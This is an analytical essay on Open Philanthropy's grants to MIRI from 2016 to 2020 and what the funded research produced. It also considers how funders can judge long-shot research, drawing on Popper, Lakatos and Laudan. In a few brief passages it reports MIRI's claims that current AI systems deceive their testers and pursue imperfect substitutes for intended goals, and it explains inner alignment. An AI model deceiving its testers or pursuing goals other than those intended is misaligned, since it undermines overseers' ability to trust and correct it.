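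A related argument for funding MIRI is that its work differed from that of other groups. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum discussion of the essay, includes a portfolio version of this argument, that MIRI's research is worth funding because it relies on a combination of assumptions no other group is exploring. This diversity has value because a project built on different assumptions may survive if the machine learning approaches all fail for one shared reason. But being different doesn't make a project more likely to succeed, and other groups may have avoided MIRI's assumptions because they thought them wrong.

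### How much one enthusiast should count

Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a research programme if it is good and a 5% chance if it isn't. If a funder consults one reviewer and that reviewer is enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 2. A funder who had given the programme a 10% chance of being good should now give it 18%.

Now suppose the funder consults ten reviewers independently and reports that it has found an enthusiast. The chance of finding at least one is 65% if the programme is good and 40% if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.6, so the probability that the programme is good should rise only from 10% to 15%. If the funder also discloses that the other nine were unenthusiastic, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the probability should rise only to 12%.

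The 2017 review probably deserves more weight than this. Most of the 2016 reviewers had read other work, and no outsider had reviewed logical induction, so Open Philanthropy did not pick its enthusiast from ten people who had all read the same paper. MIRI had said at the time that it considered logical induction more impressive than its older results, and Open Philanthropy had expected to remain uncertain until it could examine a finished paper. The review was therefore new evidence on a question Open Philanthropy had already identified.

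The reviewer's skill matters even more than the number of people consulted. If a researcher of this standard would be enthusiastic about 30% of good programmes and 2% of others, enthusiasm is 15 times as likely for a good programme, and it should raise a 10% probability that the programme is good to about 63%. A funder that knows the reviewer's record can estimate these rates, but outsiders could not, because Open Philanthropy published neither the review nor the reviewer's name. They also didn't know how many comparable researchers it had asked.

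A high-quality result may also not be useful. An outstanding machine learning researcher is well placed to say that logical induction is good mathematics, but Dewey and the advisers had their strongest doubts about whether it would make future AI systems safer. A reviewer with an interest in AI safety may have addressed that question, but Open Philanthropy introduced the review as a solution to its difficulty in judging technical quality.

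Open Philanthropy explained that it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory because of a single review. It also considered MIRI's history, its thoughtfulness about AI risk and its shared values. Open Philanthropy already knew about the last three in 2016, when they supported a grant of $500,000, so most of the increase must have come from the review and the weaker concern about signalling.

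### The 2018 dispute

In 2018 a philosopher of science who posted as Dunja criticised the renewal on the Effective Altruism Forum. She assumed for the sake of argument that AI safety was worth funding, but objected that a topic's importance doesn't show that a particular project is a good way to pursue it. Open Philanthropy had explained a $500,000 grant at length, then justified a grant more than seven times as large with a few paragraphs about an anonymous review.

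Dunja had written to both organisations. MIRI did not reply. Open Philanthropy told her that it had based its assessment largely on the expert's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share the reasoning or the expert's identity. She wanted the funder to state its criteria, have a panel assess the project's methods and goals, and consider the applicants' publication record. She also suggested an open call, so that other researchers could compete to do the same work.

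Her use of publication records was the weakest part of the objection. She first wrote that MIRI had published no journal articles since 2015 and no papers at prestigious AI conferences, then corrected herself about the conference papers. Commenters explained that conference papers matter at least as much as journal articles in computer science, and that part of the logical induction paper had appeared in the proceedings of a 2017 conference. One commenter, who disclosed that he had benefited from Open Philanthropy's money and had donated to MIRI, had once roughly compared MIRI's publication rate with that of Norwegian computer scientists. The Norwegians published about 0.5 to 1 paper per person a year, and MIRI seemed about on par.

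Dunja also compared the grant with the European Research Council's starting grants of about €1.5 million, which she said were usually enough to pay a team of five for five years, or €60,000 per person a year. In 2016, according to Open Philanthropy, MIRI said $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for 13 to 17 researchers along with its other staff, or about $230,000 per researcher. MIRI's figure includes operations, fundraising and security, so the comparison is unfair to MIRI, but the gap is large enough to make her question about efficiency reasonable.

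Several commenters defended the grant. One said that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish, and recommended asking a trusted, highly knowledgeable researcher whether the work looked sensible. Open Philanthropy had done something close to this. Another pointed out that the funder was spending its own money. Dunja replied that she was asking whether the grant was an effective way to produce knowledge, which didn't depend on whose money it was.

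A commenter called Benito gave the most detailed defence, citing hits-based giving and quoting the passages on written justification and looking overconfident from Karnofsky's essay. Benito argued that organisations create panels when they need decisions they can defend. He would have expected Open Philanthropy to use one for a grant in an established field, but he argued that alignment had no agreed questions or methods, and therefore no relevant class of experts. He said a funder looking for massive hits would occasionally appear to make silly mistakes, and he thought Open Philanthropy probably knew that this grant would look like one.

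Benito was right that the increase was smaller than it seemed. The new grant was 7.5 times the size of the old one, but it covered three years, so annual support rose to 2.5 times its previous level. It was also fair to read the short 2017 explanation as an update to the long one from 2016.

His claim that the field has no experts is harder to accept, because Open Philanthropy had justified the renewal by citing an expert. If an outstanding machine learning researcher is qualified to praise MIRI's work, then machine learning researchers who find it unimpressive are also qualified to judge it, at least on the same questions. A funder may have good reasons to trust one researcher over the others, but it can't dismiss the others on the grounds that the field has no experts.

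Dunja's call for a panel also overlooked that Open Philanthropy had assembled something very like one in 2016. Its eight outside reviewers and four advisers had been mostly unimpressed, and another panel might have reached the same verdict. In 2017, Open Philanthropy needed to explain why one later opinion justified a much larger commitment while the advisers' overall view remained sceptical.

Hits-based giving lets a funder act on a minority opinion, but it does not identify which minority opinions deserve money. Another commenter, who also preferred Open Philanthropy's approach over panels, argued similarly that a policy of not always explaining grants fully doesn't show that the explanation of this grant was adequate, especially when the funder had explained the previous grant so thoroughly.

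Dunja accepted a restatement of her position that took no view on whether the decision was good. She was asking why people in the effective altruism community acted as though they knew Open Philanthropy's strategy was good when they lacked the information to assess it. Benito largely conceded the point. An Open Philanthropy grant was often not enough to persuade him that an organisation was a better use of his own money than a GiveWell charity. He trusted the funder because of what else he had seen of its leaders and research staff. That can be a sensible reason for trust, but it applies to every grant the funder makes, so it does not strengthen the case for this one.

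She could have given a stronger reply on secrecy. Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews in 2016. If the 2017 reviewer refused even anonymous publication, Open Philanthropy could have commissioned a second review on condition that it could publish the reasoning, or stated which of its doubts the first review had answered. Neither step would have required a consensus or prevented a bold grant.

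### The 2019 and 2020 grants

Open Philanthropy then recommended two more grants. Both were larger per year than the first grant, and it published less explanation for each than it had for the second. In February 2019 it recommended further support over two years, on top of the 2017 grant, for alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops and internships. It added money that November, bringing the award to $2,652,500. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750.

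Open Philanthropy published nearly identical reasoning for both grants. It saw the basic pros and cons much as it had described them before, and it used the aggregated judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support to set the amount. It published no new review of the research and no new estimate of the research's chance of success.

Combining several people's judgements can cancel some individual errors, but it also hides the reasons for the result. If five members proposed $0, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million, the average would be $3 million, and an outsider could not tell whether it reflected moderate support from everyone or strong support from one person. The procedure also fits poorly with Karnofsky's preference for having few people make each decision.

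| Grant | Amount | Term | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Long account of the review, the doubts and the other benefits |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review, and less concern about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Earlier reasons, with the amount set by a committee |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Earlier reasons, with the amount set by a committee |
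| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

These are the grants for general support. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a separate project to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy explained the first grant most thoroughly, though it was only 3.4% of the total, and published no new case for the last two, which made up 71%. A funder needn't repeat its reasons for every grant, and the main arguments for MIRI may not have changed. But Open Philanthropy had once weighed the same arguments and decided against giving $1.5 million a year, and it never explained publicly why they now justified several times the original amount.

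MIRI called the 2020 award its largest grant to date. Together with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets. About $1.46 million of the award was to come through Open Philanthropy's new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money.

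The predicted budgets imply spending of about $7.3 million a year, compared with about $2 million in 2016. In 2017, Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to continue HRAD and learn whether it mattered. The later grants don't directly contradict his view, because MIRI could spend general support on other research, but his argument can't justify them.

General support also means that a funder pays for whatever strategy the grantee adopts. Commenters on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, still disagreed about what more money in 2016 would have funded. Wei Dai argued that it would have supported a plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI. He cited a former employee's account and a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013 and, as far as he could find, did not clearly retract until much later. The retrospective's author asked for proof that the plan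 was still current in 2016, and replied that its first step was in any case to solve agent foundations, so failing at that step would have done little harm. If the author is right, the difficulty of the theory acted as a safeguard. Karnofsky's principles required Open Philanthropy to judge the worst case of its grant, and it would have needed to know MIRI's plans to do so.

### The record against the 2016 conditions

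In its 2016 explanation, Open Philanthropy said that to renew its support after a planned two-year reassessment, it wanted a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive machine learning results, or some other new benefit. Elsewhere in the explanation it was stricter, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

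The 2017 renewal came about ten months before the planned reassessment and committed money for two years beyond it. Open Philanthropy did not cite results from the machine learning agenda or a new benefit of another kind. It said the favourable review gave it a stronger case for the value of the research. But nobody outside the organisation could read the review, so it did not make the research easier for outsiders to evaluate. On the most generous fair reading, MIRI had met half of the first condition.

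By February 2019 the two years had passed. Open Philanthropy may have done the reassessment privately, and the committee may have known of progress that MIRI did not want to make public. But if the pros and cons looked much the same as before, the main evidence for renewal was still the 2017 review. Open Philanthropy used that review to justify one increase and then, without publishing anything further, made two more grants that together were worth almost three times as much as the 2017 grant.

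None of the three later explanations included new conditions for renewal. Meanwhile, it had become harder for Open Philanthropy to stop funding MIRI. In 2016 the grant was about a quarter of MIRI's budget, and MIRI could have carried on without it. By 2020 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another of MIRI's funders, had given $300,000 when MIRI expected $600,000, and Open Philanthropy was providing more than half of MIRI's budget. If Open Philanthropy withdrew, many of the researchers it was backing as a long shot could lose their jobs.

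## What became of the funded research, and whether the bet can be scored

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, largely because of a review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which was part of its agent foundations research. By then MIRI was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, as it told donors that year (MIRI, 2017). The new directions became its largest research focus for the next few years, so much of the general support probably paid for work that none of the reviewers had assessed.

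The two programmes ended at different times and for different reasons, so they need separate verdicts.

| | Agent foundations | Directions begun in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A formal theory of how an ideal agent reasons and decides | A new basis for building AI systems that people can understand and direct |
| Method | Mathematics and philosophy | Software experiments guided by theory |
| Publication | Partial | Very little |
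| Outcome | MIRI parted with the team in June 2024 | MIRI said in December 2020 that the work had largely failed |

### The directions begun in 2017

Engineers train today's leading AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in a neural network so that its answers improve. The method works even if nobody understands how the finished network reaches its answers. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for a different foundation for AI, one that would apply as widely as gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and align. The new foundation didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use as existing methods. MIRI was also looking for parts of reasoning that a machine could carry out transparently, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it was testing some of the deeper alignment problems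 in software.

Soares thought this work could grow more easily than agent foundations because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas MIRI had only known how to speed up its older research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. He reported that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. The goal was still deconfusion, and he warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

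Soares also acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had its own ideas about which early feats would indicate progress, but he did not list them. A dated list would have given a funder something to check the work against.

### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected their release to have a specific safety benefit.

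One worry was that a theory of how to direct AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations by giving each result a lower and an upper bound. It makes the calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, became central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble.

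The policy also had practical advantages. Researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining the work to outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that they gained much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

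Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier, and it became workable partly because money was less of a constraint than before. Open Philanthropy had recommended its $3.75 million grant about a year earlier, which may have made it easier for MIRI to stop publishing the evidence that donors needed.

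Under this policy, outsiders could learn almost nothing from MIRI's silence, because they would see no results whether the research failed or succeeded in a way that MIRI considered dangerous. MIRI could still show its work to a funder in private, as it had done with logical induction in 2016, but then very few people could check the funder's judgement.

In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget unless it felt extremely well placed to be the only point of accountability. Its 2020 grant to MIRI brought its share of MIRI's predicted budgets to about 60%, while most of MIRI's research was private. Open Philanthropy did not explain publicly how it had become able to judge that research.

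### The failure announced in 2020

In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress on its new research directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". This was eight months after Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI. Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AI with human-level general abilities might arrive.

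Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. A funder would want to respond differently to each. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, another team might deserve money to try again. If the idea was sound but the problem was very hard, the funder might pay for more time or for work on a smaller problem. But if the theory was wrong, the funder should stop supporting anything based on it. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the project.

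A funder that doesn't know why a project failed should hardly change its mind about the underlying theory. Suppose it had given the theory a 50% chance of being sound, and expected a small team to fail within three years 85% of the time even with a sound theory. If projects based on a flawed theory always fail, the funder should still give the theory a 46% chance of being sound after the failure.

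A funder could learn more by seeing where the work broke down. Software that never ran properly would suggest poor execution, while software that ran as intended but was still impossible to understand would suggest a problem with the theory. Outsiders couldn't check for either because MIRI had kept the technical details private. MIRI also had not publicly named a result that would end the research, so its leaders gave up when they lost hope. They may well have been right, and MIRI deserves credit for announcing a failure that outsiders had little chance of discovering.

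Five years later, in a forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee giving a personal view called one ambitious research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 or 2021, so it may have been the last phase of the 2017 programme or a separate project.

To tell a good bet that lost from a bad one, an outsider needs to know what chance of success MIRI gave it and how accurate such estimates usually are. The employee said that MIRI seems to be well calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about 30% of the projects it gives a 30% chance work out. MIRI could show this by publishing its forecasts with their dates and outcomes. One informal forecast is already public. Soares wrote in November 2018 that nobody expected the new research to die soon, and MIRI gave up on it as a main focus about two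 years later.

### How agent foundations left MIRI

Work on agent foundations continued despite the failure in 2020. That year Scott Garrabrant published his work on Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. MIRI considered these its most interesting public work of the year, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research overall.

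According to MIRI (2025), its annual spending then fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, roughly when technical research stopped being its main focus. It turned to warning the public and policymakers about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue its work independently. AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group with restricted funding, but decided against both. It praised the team's work and did not call it a failure.

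One commenter on the announcement found this puzzling, since MIRI was calling for a halt to advanced AI development, and a halt is useful largely because it gives people time to do research like this. A MIRI staff member replied that it was good that the work existed, but that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The leaders' doubts may therefore have gone beyond timing, or they may have thought a long halt was too unlikely to plan around. Another commenter asked for a post-mortem on the whole programme.

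The researchers did not have new positions lined up. In August 2024 Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been unemployed for a little over a month and had not secured funding. He had set up a page where readers could pay for his research, but he didn't expect it to become his main income. A commenter who was helping the former team find a legal home said that they had not agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda, and that the likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for people working on their own projects.

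In December 2025 MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. Its median budget projection for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work. The 2026 projects it announced include AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

### The advisers' forecast about deep learning

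One forecast is specific enough to check. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), its technical advisers agreed that MIRI's research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

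The forecast applies only if, by 2036, AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As of October 2026, half of that time has passed and this has not happened, but it looks much more likely than it did in 2016. Deep learning has become the basis of all the leading AI systems, as the advisers thought it might. MIRI's leaders gave the speed of AI progress as their reason for losing hope in agent foundations.

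This lowers the expected value of the research even though the forecast is unresolved. Suppose an adviser in 2016 gave deep learning a 30% chance of producing transformative AI within 20 years, and gave the theory a 2% chance of helping if that happened and a 15% chance if it didn't. The overall chance of helping would be about 11%, close to Dewey's estimate. If the adviser now gave deep learning an 80% chance, the overall figure would fall to 4.6%. The research would have lost more than half its expected value, although nobody had found an error in it. The original 11% could still have been reasonable in 2016.

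If the forecast comes true, people may still disagree about why. Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would ever apply to real systems, whereas MIRI's leaders said in 2024 that it would probably come too late. If researchers never finish the theory because they can't find funding, nobody will learn whether it would have applied to real systems.

The success of deep learning has also led people to question MIRI's wider argument. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one commenter quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had not seen much potential in deep learning in 2008 and had since admitted the mistake, but that MIRI's core argument had not changed. The MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had long been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI, and that an AI powerful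 enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe whatever the method.

This reply may defend MIRI's warnings, but it doesn't help the case for agent foundations, whose value does depend on how people build AI.

### What would count as a hit

The most demanding test of MIRI's theory would be whether a working AI system uses it. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others may be able to predict its reasoning. He didn't expect them to. To him, the achievement was that researchers could now write down a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody had known how to do a few years earlier.

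But Soares also expected most of MIRI's impact to come from eventually giving AI developers a principled understanding of how to build systems they could align. By that standard there has been no hit, as MIRI implies when it now argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding.

A less demanding standard would be influence on later research. The programme did lead to further work of its own. Demski's 2020 essay "Radical Probabilism" partly explains logical induction, and he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. Kosoy's work on optimal prediction, which had received very mixed reviews as a draft in 2016, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. This work shows that the research was productive, but the research would count as a hit only if people outside the programme also found it useful for their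 own purposes.

The best candidate for a hit may be the concept of inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for, and not another goal that led to good results during training. Soares illustrates this in his update with the example of evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use birth control. In 2018 MIRI mentioned a forthcoming paper on inner alignment, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, as an example of its agent foundations work. By 2020 Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was using the concept to compare 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe. The proposals were for AI built with existing methods, so its use there is some evidence that work from MIRI can be useful for deep learning.

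It is still hard to say how much credit the grants deserve for the concept of inner alignment. Hubinger's own use of the concept doesn't show that it spread beyond MIRI, and other researchers might have identified the problem soon afterwards. Inner alignment doesn't rely on the results about logical uncertainty and self-reference that Open Philanthropy reviewed. If the concept counts as a hit, it mostly supports the decision to fund MIRI's researchers to think about alignment in general, and gives little support to HRAD.

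In the *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* discussion, a commenter asked which projects were home runs and how MIRI could tell. The employee who replied called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly, but gave no examples of outsiders using them.

Good evidence for the claim would be papers from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers with no ties to MIRI use one of the programme's definitions or theorems to solve a problem. A passing citation wouldn't be enough. MIRI cited no such papers in its December 2025 appeal, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because the appeal was for communications and policy funding.

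The employee also said that current AI systems were confirming MIRI's predictions about deception and about systems pursuing imperfect substitutes for the goals people intend. This would support MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem, which Open Philanthropy already valued in 2016, but it wouldn't show that the later mathematics was useful.

General support makes the bet even harder to score, because a funder that decides afterwards what counts as a success can nearly always find one. MIRI said that support it received in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser, so some of the money it raised as a research organisation may have helped pay for its later campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a *New York Times* bestseller. If it eventually helped bring about an international agreement on AI, a defender of the 2020 grant could call that grant a hit, but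 the success would have little to do with the case for funding theory.

### Attempts to measure a hit rate

The uncertainty about MIRI would matter less if hits-based funders had a known success rate. Wildeford tried to measure this rate but gave up in August 2017 for lack of grant records. That March, however, he and a colleague had worked out a more detailed plan for a volunteer to carry out.

The volunteer was to list the 20 largest foreign-aid funders from 1975 to 2000, including government agencies, and rate how far each relied on hits or on proven programmes. The study would then compare the five largest hits-based funders with the five largest evidence-based ones. From each funder's ten biggest grants, the volunteer would choose two likely to have had the most impact and two that were probably average. Wildeford and his colleague would rank these 40 grants without knowing who had made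 them, and the volunteer would try to quantify the grants' effects. They expected the work to take 70 hours and raised the payment from $1,500 to $2,000.

Hiding the funders' names would have reduced bias, since someone who already believes in hits-based giving might judge its grants more kindly. But the study would have included only 20 grants from hits-based funders, which is too few to measure a low hit rate. Choosing grants that look successful makes it easier to find hits, but the sample can't then be used to estimate how common they are. Looking only at the biggest grants would miss small early ones, such as the $250,000 that started MATS.

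Better records would not have solved the problem for grants like those to MIRI. Wildeford himself noted that people may never know the value of work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

In 2018 Karnofsky told EA Global that Open Philanthropy wanted "more of a track record" to point to when it eventually tried to advise other philanthropists. When asked which grants particularly excited him, he named fellowships for early-career AI researchers, work on a universal antiviral drug, an experimental treatment for sepsis, and gene drives against malaria. Coefficient Giving now lists gene drives among its disappointments. Karnofsky's list is useful because he made it before he knew the results, but it can't be used to calculate a hit rate because he gave no probabilities or deadlines.

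In the same interview, Karnofsky described a benchmark for grants meant to prevent human extinction. Open Philanthropy had looked for a project that could absorb almost unlimited money, to compare other grants against. It chose technology for quickly developing vaccines and treatments during a pandemic, and estimated the cost at about $245 trillion per extinction prevented. He stressed that the figure was only a guess.

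The $14.6 million in general support for MIRI would match this benchmark if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about 1 in 17 million. Nobody will be able to tell from humanity's survival or extinction whether the grants had an effect that small.

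## Telling a promising long shot from an unfalsifiable project

A funder can't tell from humanity's survival whether a grant to MIRI worked, so the funder needs evidence that arrives sooner. Critics of such research sometimes call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. They may be referring to its theorems, the forecasts about AI that motivate it, or the argument for funding it, but the criticism is serious only when it applies to the argument for funding.

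### Theorems, forecasts and funding cases

Readers check a theorem by looking for a faulty step in its proof. A 2016 reviewer found gaps this way in MIRI's paper on delayed feedback. No observation can refute a valid proof in any area of mathematics, so this is no objection to agent foundations. The reviewers' most serious criticisms were about whether the definitions were right and whether anyone would find the results useful, which a proof can't establish.

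Forecasts about AI can be tested against evidence, but the evidence may come too late. MIRI's leaders expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One critic complained that they rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before then, so nobody can check whether they understand AI as well as their confidence implies. MIRI's defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as a person playing chess against a strong program can be sure of losing without foreseeing any of its moves.

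The critic thought the chess comparison assumed too much, for example that AI systems would be trying to win a contest against people. Another commenter pointed out that a theory about a late event usually implies something about earlier ones. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, though perhaps not its colour.

The rules of probability support the critics here. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 50% probability, thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's AI systems will deceive their testers, and would raise the forecast's probability to 65% if they do. That person has to lower it to 40% if they don't, because 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. A MIRI employee said in 2025 that current systems were confirming MIRI's predictions about deception. If so, systems that didn't deceive their testers would have been evidence against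 MIRI's view, so the view was falsifiable to that extent.

But a funder can't choose a grant by settling how likely catastrophe is. That likelihood mostly determines how much is at stake, which is the same for every project that addresses the danger. Agent foundations research might be worth its cost even if the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, but it could also be useless against the danger MIRI's leaders predict, even if they are right.

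The decision to fund a project depends on the funding case, the argument that this money, given to these people, has a good enough chance of helping. A funding case is unfalsifiable if every result the funder could see before its next decision is equally likely whether or not the project is promising, so that no result would weaken the case. The time limit matters because a claim about what engineers will need in 2050 is testable in 2050, but a funder that renews its grants every two years has to make many decisions before then.

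Many arguments for funding are partly unfalsifiable. Much of Dewey's 25% chance that HRAD would apply to real AI systems came from the possibility that advanced AI won't resemble today's. Suppose that possibility accounted for 20 of the 25 percentage points. If researchers then tried to apply the theory to today's systems and failed completely, their failure would eliminate only the other 5 points, and the estimate would fall to 20/95, or about 21%. A funder could reasonably keep nearly the same estimate after years of failed attempts.

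### Popper and naming the failure in advance

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as a way to separate science from pseudoscience. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) summarised Popper's view that a theory is scientific if its supporters are prepared to name in advance an experiment or observation that would falsify it, and pseudoscientific if they refuse. Lakatos noted that this classifies people's methods rather than their theories, since the same proposition can become dogma or knowledge depending on how its supporters treat it.

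This makes the criterion easy to apply to grants. A funder who followed Popper would ask the applicants what would make them give up the project, rather than examine their theorems. Lakatos thought this question was always interesting to ask a Marxist, and expected a committed one to find it immoral to answer. Soares and Dewey each partly answered it. Soares mentioned early signs of progress without listing them, and Dewey wanted to see the theory applied to an existing system. Neither said how many years without success would change his mind.

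Lakatos rejected Popper's criterion because good scientists don't behave as it requires. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, people already knew that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. According to Lakatos, the physicist Walter Kaufmann published an apparent refutation of Einstein's relativity the same year the theory appeared. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks how the atmosphere affected the light, or proposes that an undiscovered planet is pulling on it. Lakatos suspected that a Newtonian asked to name a decisive experiment would have been as baffled as a Marxist. A funder that stopped paying at the first contrary result would have abandoned both Newton and Einstein.

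Meeting this criterion also doesn't make a project promising. A proposal to make AI safe within a week by proving a single theorem is falsifiable, but no one should fund it. If a project states in advance what would count as failure, its funder can later find out that the decision was a mistake, but the funder still needs a reason to fund it in the first place.

### Lakatos and the direction of a programme

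Lakatos preferred to judge a whole research programme over time. Its members protect a hard core of claims, adjust a belt of auxiliary assumptions, and follow a heuristic, or set of methods for choosing and solving problems. A programme is progressive if it leads them to discover novel facts, and degenerating if they only devise explanations for facts they already know. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time after both men had died. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that workers in capitalist countries would grow poorer, and when living standards rose, they explained the failure with a theory of imperialism.

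Agent foundations fits this description fairly well. Its hard core is the view that people need to understand ideal reasoning before they can build a trustworthy reasoner, and its definitions and algorithms belong to the belt. The philosopher who criticised the 2017 renewal suggested that alignment research had no heuristic. That seems too harsh for MIRI, whose researchers had a recognisable method. They described a problem precisely, proposed a solution that ignored limits on computing power, and found out why it failed.

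Novel facts are harder to find, because mathematics doesn't predict observations. The closest equivalent would be a definition that settles a question its inventors weren't considering. A funder who followed Lakatos would therefore ask whether the theory had begun to solve problems it wasn't built for, or whether its researchers were mostly repairing earlier definitions.

Lakatos's history of the ether, in his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, shows how hard such judgements are to make at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. In 1881 Albert Michelson tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found none. Hendrik Lorentz showed that Michelson had miscalculated, since the leading ether theory predicted only half the effect he had looked for. Michelson repeated the experiment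 with Edward Morley in 1887 and again found nothing. Lorentz then proposed that moving through the ether changes the dimensions of objects. He admitted that nobody could test this yet, because the forces between molecules were unknown.

George FitzGerald independently proposed a testable version of the same idea, and experiments soon refuted it. Both men changed an assumption to save the ether after a failure, but FitzGerald's change gave critics a new way to prove him wrong. Applicants who revise their theory after a failure are doing normal science. The warning sign for a funder is a series of revisions that never expose the theory to a new test.

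Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a programme. He wrote that budding programmes may take decades to become progressive and that scientists can never rationally rule out that a degenerating one will recover. Paul Feyerabend objected, in another chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave, that such standards have practical force only with a time limit, because apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But anyone who sets a limit faces the same complaint Lakatos had made against Popper's quick refutations, that if it is reasonable to wait, there is no clear reason not to wait a little longer.

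In a later reply, Lakatos said that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to do. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they didn't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. But he added that journal editors should reject these researchers' papers and research foundations should refuse them money, so funders would still need the time limit. Lakatos conceded that such decisions could be controversial and would require common sense.

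A funder can answer Feyerabend's question more easily than a philosopher can. A foundation can stop funding a theory after six years because another project could use the money, without claiming that the theory is false. Its deadline may be somewhat arbitrary, like any budget, and still be better than none. Lakatos can't tell the funder when that deadline should be, though. In 2016, technical research had been MIRI's main activity for only about three years, so he might well have called for patience.

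### Laudan and rates of progress

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished deciding to pursue an idea from deciding to accept it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals (von Eckardt, 1990, *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*). The rate measures how effectively the tradition's theories solve problems over time.

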